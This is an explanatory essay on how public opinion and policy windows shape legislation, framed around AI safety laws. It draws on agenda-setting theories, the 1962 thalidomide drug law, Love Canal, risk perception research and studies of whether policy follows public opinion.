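# When public opinion opens and closes windows for AI safety legislation

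## What are a policy image, a policy venue and a policy window?

AI safety legislation aims to prevent severe harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such laws may require developers to test their models, publish safety plans or report serious incidents. They may also make developers liable for damage or limit what they can build. Examples include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, and the duties that the European Union's AI Act places on makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have been another. Rules on deepfakes, hiring software or children's use of chatbots deal with other harms and fall outside the category, though they compete for the same legislators' attention.

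Legislatures have often left a new technology alone while people saw it as promising, then taken it up once people saw it as dangerous. But the public also turns against many things that legislatures never take up. Political scientists study this gap between public opinion and legislative action as part of agenda-setting, the process by which a few problems out of thousands get the attention of people with the power to act.

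A policy image is the mix of facts and feelings through which the public understands a policy or a technology. Nuclear power's image was first one of economic progress and later one of danger. An image has a favourable or unfavourable tone. Tone is separate from salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Someone can dislike AI without considering it when they vote. A policy venue is an institution with authority to decide on an issue, such as a committee, an agency, a court, a state or a city. A policy window is a short period in which a proposal has a real chance of becoming law.

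### Why the losing side wants a bigger fight

Much of this work starts from an observation by the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), that a fight changes when someone joins it, whatever the newcomer does. So the winning side has a reason to keep the matter private, while the losing side has a reason to bring in outsiders. Schattschneider thought that pressure politics begins when the losers in a private conflict find their position intolerable and "appeal to public authority for relief".

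The choice of who decides an issue is therefore never neutral. Schattschneider argued that one of the surest ways to stop a conflict from growing is to provide no arena for it. A losing side that finds one arena closed will look for another. Political scientists call this venue shopping, which means taking an issue to the institution most likely to decide it in one's favor. Schattschneider also warned that the worst danger to a cause is usually a bigger, unrelated conflict that draws away its audience.

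### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon, another American political scientist, asked in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* why some proposals get serious consideration and others never do. He built on the "garbage can" model of how organisations make decisions, which Cohen, March and Olsen proposed in 1972. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts that in this model, problems, answers, decision-makers and occasions for deciding exist independently and combine unpredictably. Some of the answers are "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

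Kingdon described policymaking as three streams. The problem stream contains conditions that people have come to see as needing action, whether because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and revise proposals, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream includes the public mood, elections, changes of administration and pressure from organised interests. Each stream mostly runs at its own pace. Occasionally a policy window opens, and someone can join the three. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress that this chance is usually brief.

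Someone has to do the joining, and Kingdon calls that person a policy entrepreneur. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, quote the original definition: "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". These entrepreneurs put time and reputation into a proposal, wait for a chance to pass it, and then present it as the answer to the problem everyone is suddenly talking about. This is somewhat opportunistic, but it needn't be dishonest, and a legislature in a hurry can seldom write a good bill from scratch.

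The chance is often a disaster. Thomas Birkland, who studied the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills in *After Disaster* (1997), gave the standard definition of a focusing event. It is a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or suggests that greater harm may follow. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. The last condition matters because officials and industries normally hear of a problem first and can quietly settle what sort of problem it is, but in a focusing event they lose that head start.

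### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed a different account in the early 1990s, and *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) reviews the evidence for it. They argue that a president or legislature can deal with only a few issues at once, so government leaves the rest to policy subsystems, the small sets of officials, firms and experts who normally settle an issue out of public view. They call a subsystem dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly.

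A favourable image protects the monopoly. As long as most people think of a subject as technical and beneficial, outsiders feel neither qualified nor inclined to interfere. The subsystem handles complaints with small adjustments, and policy barely changes, sometimes for decades. The monopoly comes under threat when opponents establish a rival image. A legislator who stayed out of debates about reactor engineering may speak up about danger to constituents. New people claim a right to decide, and they bring the issue into venues where the old experts have less control. These newcomers typically want change, and their hearings and lawsuits make news, which spreads the new image and draws in more newcomers.

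This is positive feedback, a process in which each change makes the next one more likely. Baumgartner and colleagues compare it to dropping grains of sand on a pile, where most grains have little effect but one more of the same size can set off a landslide. Attention later fades, but the new agencies and rules remain and the issue settles into a new routine. The theory is called punctuated equilibrium because sudden changes interrupt long periods of stability.

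Baumgartner and colleagues use crime policy in the 1960s as one illustration. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings all rose together late in the decade. They decline to say which of these three trends drove the others. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

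They also ran a statistical test. If governments adjusted smoothly to circumstances, yearly budget changes would form a bell curve. The researchers took sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003 and plotted each category's yearly percentage change, adjusted for inflation. They found more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more very large ones than a bell curve would have. This is good evidence that government spending changes in sudden jumps, but weaker evidence for why, because budget figures don't show policy images or venues. The theory also doesn't predict when changes will happen. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that precise causal links may be impossible to specify, and that an issue can reach the top of the agenda without producing major change, because opponents often weaken a reform when the decision is made.

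### What starts a change

The two theories overlap a good deal, and Baumgartner and colleagues even borrow Kingdon's window of opportunity to describe the crime case. They differ on how change begins. For Kingdon, the streams run separately until something happens in the problem stream or the politics stream, and advocates need to be ready when it does. Baumgartner and Jones allow for such shocks but don't require them. Pressure can build inside a subsystem through small events until a minor one sets off a larger change, and advocates can add to the pressure by attacking the image or finding a friendlier venue. An advocate who accepted only Kingdon's theory would draft a bill and wait, while one who accepted Baumgartner and Jones's would also look for a sympathetic state legislature.

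Kingdon interviewed Washington insiders and largely accepted their view that the media played a limited part in the policy process. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, think this was a mistake. They argue that coverage amplifies some signals over others, sets a tone for later action, and both prompts official activity and responds to it. However, Wolfe's own study of bills in Congress found that coverage affected how fast a bill became law but had no direct effect on whether it did.

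### Where an American bill can die

Either kind of change has to get through institutions that can stop it at many points. In Congress, a bill goes first to a committee, and most bills go no further. The committee's chair has great power over which bills it takes up. In the Senate, 60 of the 100 members must agree to end debate before most bills can come to a vote, so 41 can block them; certain budget bills are the main exception. The president can veto a bill that passes both chambers, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each.

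Each of the fifty states has its own legislature and a governor who can veto bills. States can regulate most subjects unless federal law prevents it. Congress can deliberately bar them from making their own rules on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. Until it does, a campaign that has stalled in Congress can move to a state legislature, such as California's or New York's. Baumgartner and colleagues make the general point that the same division of authority that blocks reform in quiet times also gives reformers other places to pursue it.

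### The drug law of 1962

The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which still shape how the United States approves medicines, illustrate both theories. Under the previous law, from 1938, a company had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked, and its application took effect automatically after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did nothing. The 1938 law also followed a disaster. FDA historian John Swann explains in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that a company in 1937 sold a medicine dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze. Patients died, and bills that had been floundering in Congress began to move.

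Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, wanted cheaper medicines. In 1959 he opened hearings on the drug industry in the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, which he chaired, so drug regulation came before people who worked on monopoly. The bill that followed in April 1961 sought to limit drug patents. According to MDedge, a medical news site, Kefauver's draft would have refused a patent on a modified drug unless it worked significantly better than the original, and would have let any manufacturer sell a patented drug after three years in return for royalties.

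The bill also required proof that drugs worked, and the origin of that clause illustrates Kingdon's policy stream. In a National Library of Medicine interview, *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), Ellenbogen, who drafted drug bills for the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, insisted that the department had been considering such a rule long before Kefauver proposed one. Officials aired the idea at the hearings and Kefauver took it up. Ellenbogen had a stake in who got the credit, and his interviewer, historian Richard McFadyen, had got the impression from the files that Kefauver had prompted the FDA to act. Either way, the proposal was in circulation before any scandal.

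By the spring of 1962 the patent provisions were in trouble. Wilbur Cohen, who managed the department's legislation, remembered the patent question in 1961 as "problem number 37" on a list headed by education and Medicare. The subcommittee cut most of the patent provisions. President Kennedy's *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing* (1962) accepted that compulsory licensing needed more study and asked the chairman of the full Judiciary Committee, James Eastland, to pass the rest. In the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974), another interview by McFadyen, Cohen recalled that Kennedy later suggested a patent compromise with Kefauver. Cohen refused to pursue it without a direct order because he thought it would not gain a single vote. Around the start of June, Cohen met in a room beside Eastland's office with the drug industry's lawyer,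 Lloyd Cutler, and a lawyer for the committee's Republicans to settle what could pass. Nobody from Kefauver's staff was there, which kept the conflict small in Schattschneider's sense.

Kefauver then brought national attention to thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries also gave for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, 8,000 to 10,000 cases worldwide by Swann's figures. It never went on sale in the United States, because an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, kept rejecting the evidence for its safety. The link to birth defects became public in Germany late in 1961. An American cardiologist, Helen Taussig, told Congress about it in the spring of 1962, and the *New York Times* and the Associated Press ran a few reports, but these had little effect. In July Kefauver's staff gave the story of Kelsey and the near miss to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the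 front page, and it spread widely. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Kefauver wanted to revive a bill that was losing momentum. Americans also learned that the manufacturer had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for supposed trials, and that about 20,000 patients had taken them.

Within weeks, President Kennedy (1962) sent Eastland amendments to strengthen the bill, with the emphasis now on safety, in *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The Senate approved the bill unanimously in August. The House approved the final text by 347 to 0 on 4 October, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress*, and Kennedy signed it six days later.

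Much of what passed had been proposed months earlier. Kennedy's April letter backed a requirement that drugs be effective, and asked for reports of adverse effects, stronger inspections and the power to withdraw approval from doubtful drugs. The thalidomide scandal won the votes to pass the bill and prompted some new provisions in response to the thalidomide trials. *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*, a newspaper report, highlights an amendment that let the government require animal tests before human trials. The best-known change, proof of effectiveness, had little to do with the scandal, because the complaint against thalidomide was that it caused birth defects, not that it failed as a sedative.

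In Kingdon's terms, Kefauver attached an existing solution to a new problem. The policy stream already held a finished bill when the public mood turned within days, and an entrepreneur was ready to connect them. Baumgartner and Jones's account starts earlier, with three years of hearings that had already damaged the industry's image. One former drug executive had testified that some products did not work. The image of dangerous pills in the family medicine cabinet then moved the bill from a committee room, where the industry had a say, to the newspapers and the president's press conferences. Both theories fit this case easily, but that is a reason for some caution about each, because they are loose enough to fit most cases after the fact.

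For months after the disaster, thalidomide failed Birkland's last test because officials and doctors knew of the danger while most of the American public did not. Kefauver's office then made it a focusing event in the United States. Kingdon seems right here to stress the role of the entrepreneur, but wrong to have a low opinion of the press. McFadyen thought a law probably would not have passed otherwise. That may be a little strong, since the White House and the industry's lawyer were already bargaining over terms, but a bill from those talks would surely have been weaker.

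The law dropped Kefauver's original aim of lowering drug prices. The new image was about safety and gave senators no reason to take on patents, so the limits on patents and the compulsory licences stayed out. Time's *New Drug Law* (1962) predicted that no medicine would get cheaper as a result and that some might cost a few cents more.

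## What turns the image of a technology from benign to threatening?

In July 1962 many Americans began to think of pills as a danger to unborn babies, though few had learned anything about how the government approves drugs. Political scientists, psychologists and sociologists have proposed several mechanisms for such shifts. The evidence is much better for some than for others, and because the mechanisms tend to operate together, it is hard to say how much each contributes.

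### A different aspect gets the attention

The image of a technology can change even when hardly anyone's beliefs about it do. Suppose a voter believes that the local chemical plant provides good jobs and also that it pollutes the river. While the newspapers write about jobs, the voter thinks of the plant as an employer and wants the council to leave it alone. When dead fish wash up and the newspapers write about the river, the same voter wants inspections, without having changed either belief.

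Communication researchers call the newspapers' part in this "attribute agenda setting". According to Wolfe and colleagues' summary of the research, coverage that dwells on some characteristics of an issue influences how people understand it, and certain characteristics also make the issue seem more important. Coverage of the dead fish would probably do both, since they make the plant look bad and are a better story than its payroll. Tone and salience can therefore change together, though they are distinct.

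Favourable and hostile images of a technology usually coexist, as the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani found for nuclear power, so a "flip" is mostly a change in which image comes to mind first. This makes polls hard to interpret. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its calculated risk figures and didn't know which technology the figures described. If that is right, people associate the name with things that the figures alone don't bring to mind. Because the images coexist, an old one can also return once attention moves on. None of this explains why attention moved in the first place.

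### Experts disagree in public

A technology's image can turn threatening when experts contradict each other in public. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) note in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that because risk analysis has a scientific aura, each side in a dispute produces its own assessment and works hard to persuade officials and the public that it is the better science. They think these disputes widen the gap between expert and public judgment and often erode confidence in the whole process. This is plausible, but they mention it only in passing and do not test it.

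Love Canal, a chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York, fits the claim well. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes the case in detail. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned waterway with more than 21,000 tons of waste, covered it with dirt and sold it to the city's board of education for one dollar. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses followed. The canal overflowed after heavy rains in 1976, and the local press began to report residents' fears about their health.

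Early in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed low levels of carcinogens in basements near Love Canal and said they were not threatening. In August the state's health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril" and told people to stay out of their basements. The local health department had studies that found no sign of leukaemia, but it gave residents sheets of figures without explaining them. Within days of President Carter declaring an emergency there, scientists who had re-examined the evidence began to signal that officials were overstating the danger.

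A resident had no good way to tell which of these people was right. Residents are reassured only if the experts more or less agree, but a single credible-sounding expert can alarm them, so public disagreement probably favours the alarming side even when the evidence doesn't. Precautions can also cause alarm. When the commissioner wanted to move 25 pregnant women and children under two out of the area temporarily, the families who would stay behind asked why their own health mattered less.

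### Someone is to blame

People also want to know who caused a harm. The American political scientist Deborah Stone argues in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) that a bad condition becomes a political problem when people stop seeing it as fate and start seeing it as something that people caused and could prevent.

*Developing Causal Stories*, a section of a public policy textbook, describes Stone's four kinds of story. In an accidental story, the harm comes from nature or luck, as with a hurricane, and nobody is at fault. In an intentional story, someone knowingly caused the harm, such as a company that chose profit over controlling its pollution. In an inadvertent story, the harm is an unintended side effect of a deliberate act, and this category includes carelessness. In a mechanical story, the harm comes from something that people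 set up and that then ran as designed, such as a machine or an office following its rules.

People accused of causing harm want the public to see it as an accident, or at worst an unforeseeable side effect, while their critics want it seen as intentional, or at least negligent. In 1962 the manufacturer's supposed trials of thalidomide made it much harder to describe the episode as bad luck. At Love Canal, blame could fall on several parties. Hooker had dumped the waste, but the local government had developed the land, and residents screamed at Governor Hugh Carey that he was killing their children. Identifying a culprit also suggests a remedy, such as liability, a word that appears in the full title of Superfund, the law that came out of Love Canal.

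Kasperson and colleagues support part of this. They observe that the wider consequences of an accident often depend less on deaths and injuries than on whether institutions seem able to control the risk, whether a major participant can be blamed, and whether the process looks fair. But Stone's scheme classifies stories and doesn't predict which one will win. Blame also can't be strictly necessary, because Birkland's focusing events include earthquakes and hurricanes, which nobody causes, though people may well argue afterwards about who allowed houses on the fault line.

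### Some risks frighten people more than their death toll predicts

Most people judge risk differently from engineers, who usually define it as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. On that definition, one certain death and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people are the same. In the late 1970s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked experts, students and members of two civic groups to rate thirty technologies and activities on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it is familiar and whether they dread it. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on all the undesirable qualities.

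All four groups, including the experts, gave similar ratings. Experts and the public therefore seem to disagree less about whether nuclear power has these frightening qualities than about whether a measure of risk should include them. According to the later research summarised in *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018), people call for stricter regulation of dreaded hazards than of others with the same death toll. People dread nuclear accidents, plane crashes and terrorism because these seem uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic, but they don't dread food additives or chlorinated water.

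Slovic also argued that people read some accidents as signals of worse to come. A mishap in a poorly understood technology may reveal that the people in charge don't control it, while a bus crash reveals nothing new about buses. Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. The radiation probably killed nobody, yet the accident ruined the utility's finances, brought stricter rules for the whole nuclear industry, and may have increased worry about genetic engineering and chemical manufacturing.

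However, events don't move all these perceptions in the same direction. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compares a small survey taken just before the 1986 reactor disaster with a second one taken just after it. Respondents in the second survey dreaded nuclear power more and thought its risks were better known, but they rated those risks as less severe. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, but the result suggests that an accident can make a technology more frightening without making it seem more deadly.

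Researchers disagree about whether the public is making a mistake here. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, concludes that people make many errors about risk and that sensible law will follow statistical evidence instead. Kasperson and colleagues reject the distinction between true risk and socially distorted risk. They say public alarm partly corrects technical estimates, which leave out harms such as lost trust.

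They also give an example that is awkward for Sunstein. In 1984 the EPA assessed a fumigant called ethylene dibromide while the country was anxious about chemicals in food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two routes, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. Public worry can therefore influence statistical evidence before it reaches a legislator. Sunstein could fairly reply that this is an argument for better statistics.

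### Fear grows in the retelling

Kasperson and colleagues propose a framework they call the social amplification of risk. Information about a hazard passes through a series of "stations", which include the scientist who assesses it, the regulator, the press, activist groups, and friends and relatives. Each station drops some of the signal, strengthens some of it and attaches meanings. Kasperson and colleagues suspect that adding or removing symbols, such as "big business", changes a message more than anything else. The public reaction can then lead to further effects, such as falling house prices, lawsuits or new regulation.

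The process can also reduce public concern. Kasperson and colleagues list serious hazards that drew little public interest, including indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and aflatoxin, a potent carcinogen found in peanut butter. These cases show that real danger is not enough to produce a hostile image. The framework doesn't predict which hazards will be amplified and which played down, though, and Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged that it was not yet a full theory.

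Psychologists have since tested one link, the passing of a message from person to person. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015) reports an experiment in which messages about a risk gradually lost their content as people passed them on, while the sense of danger grew. Jagiello and Hills then compared a dreaded topic, nuclear energy, with a milder one, food additives. They arranged 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, in 14 chains, seven for each topic. The first person in each chain read four news articles with a balance of good and bad points and wrote a message for the next person, who saw only that message and wrote another.

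The messages became more negative further along the chains. Overall, 74 percent of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, against 65 percent for food additives. Participants' own estimates of the risk rose by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and those who already knew something about the topic shifted less. Whether dread speeds up this process is less clear. The increase in negativity along the chain was statistically significant for nuclear energy and not for food additives, but a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends. Opinions also moved by about the same amount on both topics.

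Jagiello and Hills also tested a remedy by splitting each chain at the sixth position and giving the person in one branch the original articles as well as the latest message. These participants distorted fewer statements than their counterparts (20 percent against 61 percent) and introduced more new ones, but their messages about nuclear energy were not significantly less negative. This is some evidence against the hope that balanced information can undo a scare, but with only seven messages in each branch, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

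### People take their cue from each other

Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, a law professor, explain how such beliefs can spread quickly through a community where few people know much. In an informational cascade, people who lack reliable information infer what is true from what others appear to believe. Each person's inference is reasonable, but the next person takes every new believer as further evidence, even though that believer added none. In a reputational cascade, people say what will win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think.

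Both kinds of cascade rely on the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The more people talk about a danger, the more examples people can recall, so the danger seems likelier and people talk about it more. Kuran and Sunstein call this combination an availability cascade, and a person who tries to start one an availability entrepreneur.

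Their leading example of an availability entrepreneur is Lois Gibbs, who lived near Love Canal. After reading the local newspaper's reports in June 1978, Gibbs went door to door with a petition, became president of the homeowners' association and urged residents to report every symptom, even a couple of extra pimples. The association once took two coffins, one child-sized, to the state capitol to stay in the news. Early in 1979, researchers told Congress that rates of miscarriage and nervous breakdown in the area were very high. Other scientists later discredited these data, but at the time anyone who questioned them risked fierce criticism.

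In May 1980 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study that reported damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. A panel of experts found no good evidence of serious health effects, but its finding got almost no attention. Residents held two EPA officials hostage at their homeowners' association's headquarters, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Polls found that 80 percent of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. Congress passed Superfund that year, with $1.6 billion to spend over five years.

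The EPA had been drafting such a law before the publicity began, much as officials had discussed requiring proof that drugs were effective before the thalidomide scandal. The agency already had a proposal when Gibbs spread the perception of danger, so the availability entrepreneur and the policy entrepreneur needn't be the same person or even on friendly terms.

The image persisted even after studies failed to support it. In 1982 an EPA study of 6,000 samples found no contamination in the evacuated area, and later health studies found nothing abnormal among the residents. In 1987 Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, ahead of water pollution and the thinning ozone layer. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to clean-ups.

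Kuran and Sunstein chose cases they regard as mistaken scares, and they admit in a footnote that opening with a vivid story exploits the habit they describe. But their theory doesn't require the belief to be false. They count the civil rights struggle and campaigns against smoking as possible availability cascades, and they accept that such campaigns can do good by overcoming public inertia. The fact that a fear spread by cascade is therefore weak evidence about whether it is justified. The alarm over thalidomide spread just as fast and was justified. The 80 percent weren't necessarily deluded either, since someone could sensibly want the government to clean up toxic dumps whether or not this one had hurt anybody.

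The two kinds of cascade are also hard to tell apart. At a public meeting, a neighbour who has come to believe the frightening version looks the same as one who is just keeping quiet. The difference affects how long the image lasts. A reputational cascade may collapse quickly once a few people dare to dissent, because many participants never believed the frightening version. An informational cascade probably needs new evidence to end, and at Love Canal even that did little.

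### News arrives in storms

News coverage of a problem seldom builds steadily. Jagiello and Hills note that after doctors diagnosed the first Ebola case in the United States, Twitter posts mentioning the disease rose from 100 to 6,000 a minute and soon included false claims that it spread through air, water and food. Political scientists call a sudden, large and lasting surge of news about one subject a media storm. Stefaan Walgrave, Amber Boydstun and colleagues have argued that a story during a media storm does more to prompt congressional hearings than a similar story in an ordinary week.

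There is good reason to expect Congress to react to media storms. Members receive far more information than they can use, and a single article competes with all of it for their attention. A storm shows them that their colleagues, opponents and constituents are all looking at the same issue, so others will notice if they ignore it. But hearings take much less effort than laws, so even a strong reaction may end with hearings.

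A more serious objection is that the press may follow officials rather than lead them. According to Bennett's indexing theory (1990), journalists tend to stay within the range of views that officials already express. The thalidomide story partly fits, because a senator's staff gave it to the *Washington Post*. At Love Canal, local reporters were writing about residents' fears before the emergency declarations, but the huge national coverage of 1980 drew on a study that the Justice Department had commissioned.

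Baumgartner and Jones found cases where media coverage led government activity and cases where it followed. Wolfe and colleagues care less about which came first than about how each feeds the other. Their example is crime in the mid-1980s, when rising crime drew coverage and public concern, which led to more government activity and then more coverage. The cycle continued after crime had stopped rising.

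That is reasonable for a theory of the whole system, but less satisfying for anyone trying to change a technology's image. If reporters mostly follow officials, a campaign group needs to win a senator's support before it needs to set up a press office.

### Why the moment is hard to predict

Even if every mechanism so far is at work and a pollster has measured opinion perfectly, it might still be impossible to say whether a technology's image is about to turn. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined a riot in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will.

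Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 then joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows, because everyone else would join only if at least two people were already rioting. The riot ends with one participant, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference no survey would detect. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

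In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)). If 60 percent have joined, everyone whose threshold is 60 percent or less will have joined by the next step. The process stops when F(r) = r, meaning everyone who would join at the present level already has.

The effect also appears in less neatly arranged crowds. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the curve is narrow, almost nobody has a very low threshold and hardly anyone riots. As the curve widens, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. When the standard deviation, a measure of spread, reaches about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100.

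Chance also affects how many people riot. Suppose the original thresholds, from 0 to 99 percent, are equally common in a large city, and 100 residents gather at random. Granovetter calculates a 37 percent chance that nobody in the crowd has a threshold of zero, and a 14 percent chance that exactly one person has a threshold of zero and nobody has a threshold of one. More than half of such crowds would therefore have at most one rioter, even though they all come from the same city.

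The same reasoning applies to calling a technology dangerous in public. Some people will do it alone, others once a few colleagues have, and many only when it has become normal. Polls measure what people say they think, but not how many others each person needs to hear before speaking up. A gap in the distribution of these thresholds can keep a worried public quiet. Two countries with the same poll numbers could therefore react differently to similar accidents, even without deep cultural differences.

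Granovetter did not test the model on real events, and it depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed that assumption in a computer simulation where people usually act on their thresholds but join too early or hang back about 3 percent of the time on average. These errors often made crowds easier to predict. At Granovetter's critical point, with strict thresholds, about a quarter of the simulated crowds reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With occasional errors, every crowd eventually joined in, because sooner or later someone joined before their threshold was met and others followed.

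Erratic behaviour can also start an unexpected cascade in crowds with too few instigators to set one off otherwise. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring.

Group size also makes a large difference in the results. With 1,000 people, the outcome at the critical point soon became certain, while with ten it stayed very uncertain. This may make national opinion easier to forecast, since national publics are enormous, but people listen mainly to those around them, not to the whole country. Much smaller groups, such as the editors of a few newspapers or the members of one subcommittee, often make the decisions that turn a scare into a national story.

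## When does a change in public opinion change the law?

Legislators often leave the law as it is even after a technology's public image has changed. Political scientists have studied for decades how often policy follows opinion, and their answers range from "usually" to "hardly ever", partly because they measure two different things. Responsiveness means that a proposal becomes more likely to pass as more people support it, while congruence means that the law matches what the majority wants. Suppose a proposal has a 20 percent chance of passing when 40 percent of the public backs it, and a 40 percent chance when 70 percent does. Policy in this example is responsive but often not congruent, because most proposals with 70 percent support still fail.

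### How often policy follows

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared American polls with government policy from 1935 to 1979. They identified 357 clear shifts in what the public wanted and checked what policy did up to about a year afterwards. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43 percent of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22 percent and did not change in 33 percent, with a few too unclear to classify. When policy changed, it therefore moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time. The match was closest for large, lasting shifts on salient issues. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion was often a direct cause of policy and influenced it more than policy influenced opinion, though a war or a scandal could have moved both.

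In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies of whether public opinion affects policy. Opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests, and its effect stayed strong when researchers accounted for interest groups, parties and elites. The effect was stronger on issues that mattered more to the public. These figures probably overstate the public's influence a little, because pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already in the news.

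In a 2012 study, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public support in each American state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education, and compared it with the state's law. Greater support made a state much more likely to have a policy, but the law agreed with the majority only about half the time, no better than chance. Matches were more common on salient issues and in states with more professional legislatures.

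### Whose opinion counts

Average Americans' support for a policy had little effect on whether it was adopted, after accounting for the views of affluent people and interest groups, according to a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. The study used 1,779 survey questions about specific policy changes, put to Americans between 1981 and 2002. Gilens had estimated support for each change among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and recorded whether it happened within four years. He and Page then added the positions of organised interest groups and tested the influence of the different groups together. Going from the lowest to the highest support among the affluent raised a proposal's chance of adoption by 76 percentage points. The equivalent figure was 56 points for interest groups and 3 for the average citizen.

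Newspapers and television programmes reported this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy. However, people in the middle and at the 90th percentile want nearly the same things, so it is very hard to tell whose wishes the government follows. The correlation between their preferences across the 1,779 questions is 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Bashir (2015) used a simulation to try to show that this overlap could hide a real influence. Average citizens had a substantial influence of 0.41 in the simulation, but over 20 percent of the datasets produced estimates near zero. Gilens replied that Bashir had kept an unrepresentative 5 percent or so of the datasets generated, and had shrunk the citizens' influence by converting outcomes to yes or no. Without those two steps, fewer than 1 percent of the estimates were near zero. Gilens had the stronger argument, but it didn't settle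 the question.

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of affluent and middle-income people agreed on 89.6 percent of the proposals they studied. In the 185 cases where the two groups disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The affluent did a little better at getting new laws passed. A proposal that they favoured and the middle-income group opposed became policy 37 percent of the time, against 26 percent when the positions were reversed.

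Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that even when the two groups differ in how much they support a proposal, they usually rank the same proposals highest and lowest. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that getting what you want is different from having influence, since a group that always agrees with a more powerful one will do well only until the two disagree.

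Enns (2026) later raised a more damaging objection in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. To separate the groups, Gilens had looked at proposals on which their support differed by more than ten points. Enns shows that this choice produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears in the combined data.

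A made-up example shows how combining data can hide the influence of the poor. Suppose the affluent like one set of proposals more than the poor do. These pass 30 percent of the time when 30 percent of the poor back them, and 40 percent of the time when 50 percent do. The poor like a second set, of equal size, more than the affluent do. These pass 20 percent of the time when 50 percent of the poor back them, and 30 percent of the time when 70 percent do. Within each set, more support among the poor makes a proposal more likely to pass. But when the sets are combined, the pass rate is 30 percent at every level of support, so the poor seem to have no influence.

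Enns generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which rich and poor had exactly equal influence and analysed them using Gilens's method. This typically put the influence of the poor at about zero and that of the affluent at three times its true value, almost exactly what Gilens had reported from the real data. But Enns also found that the corrected method would show the poor having influence even if politicians ignored them completely, so the data can't settle whether the poor have influence.

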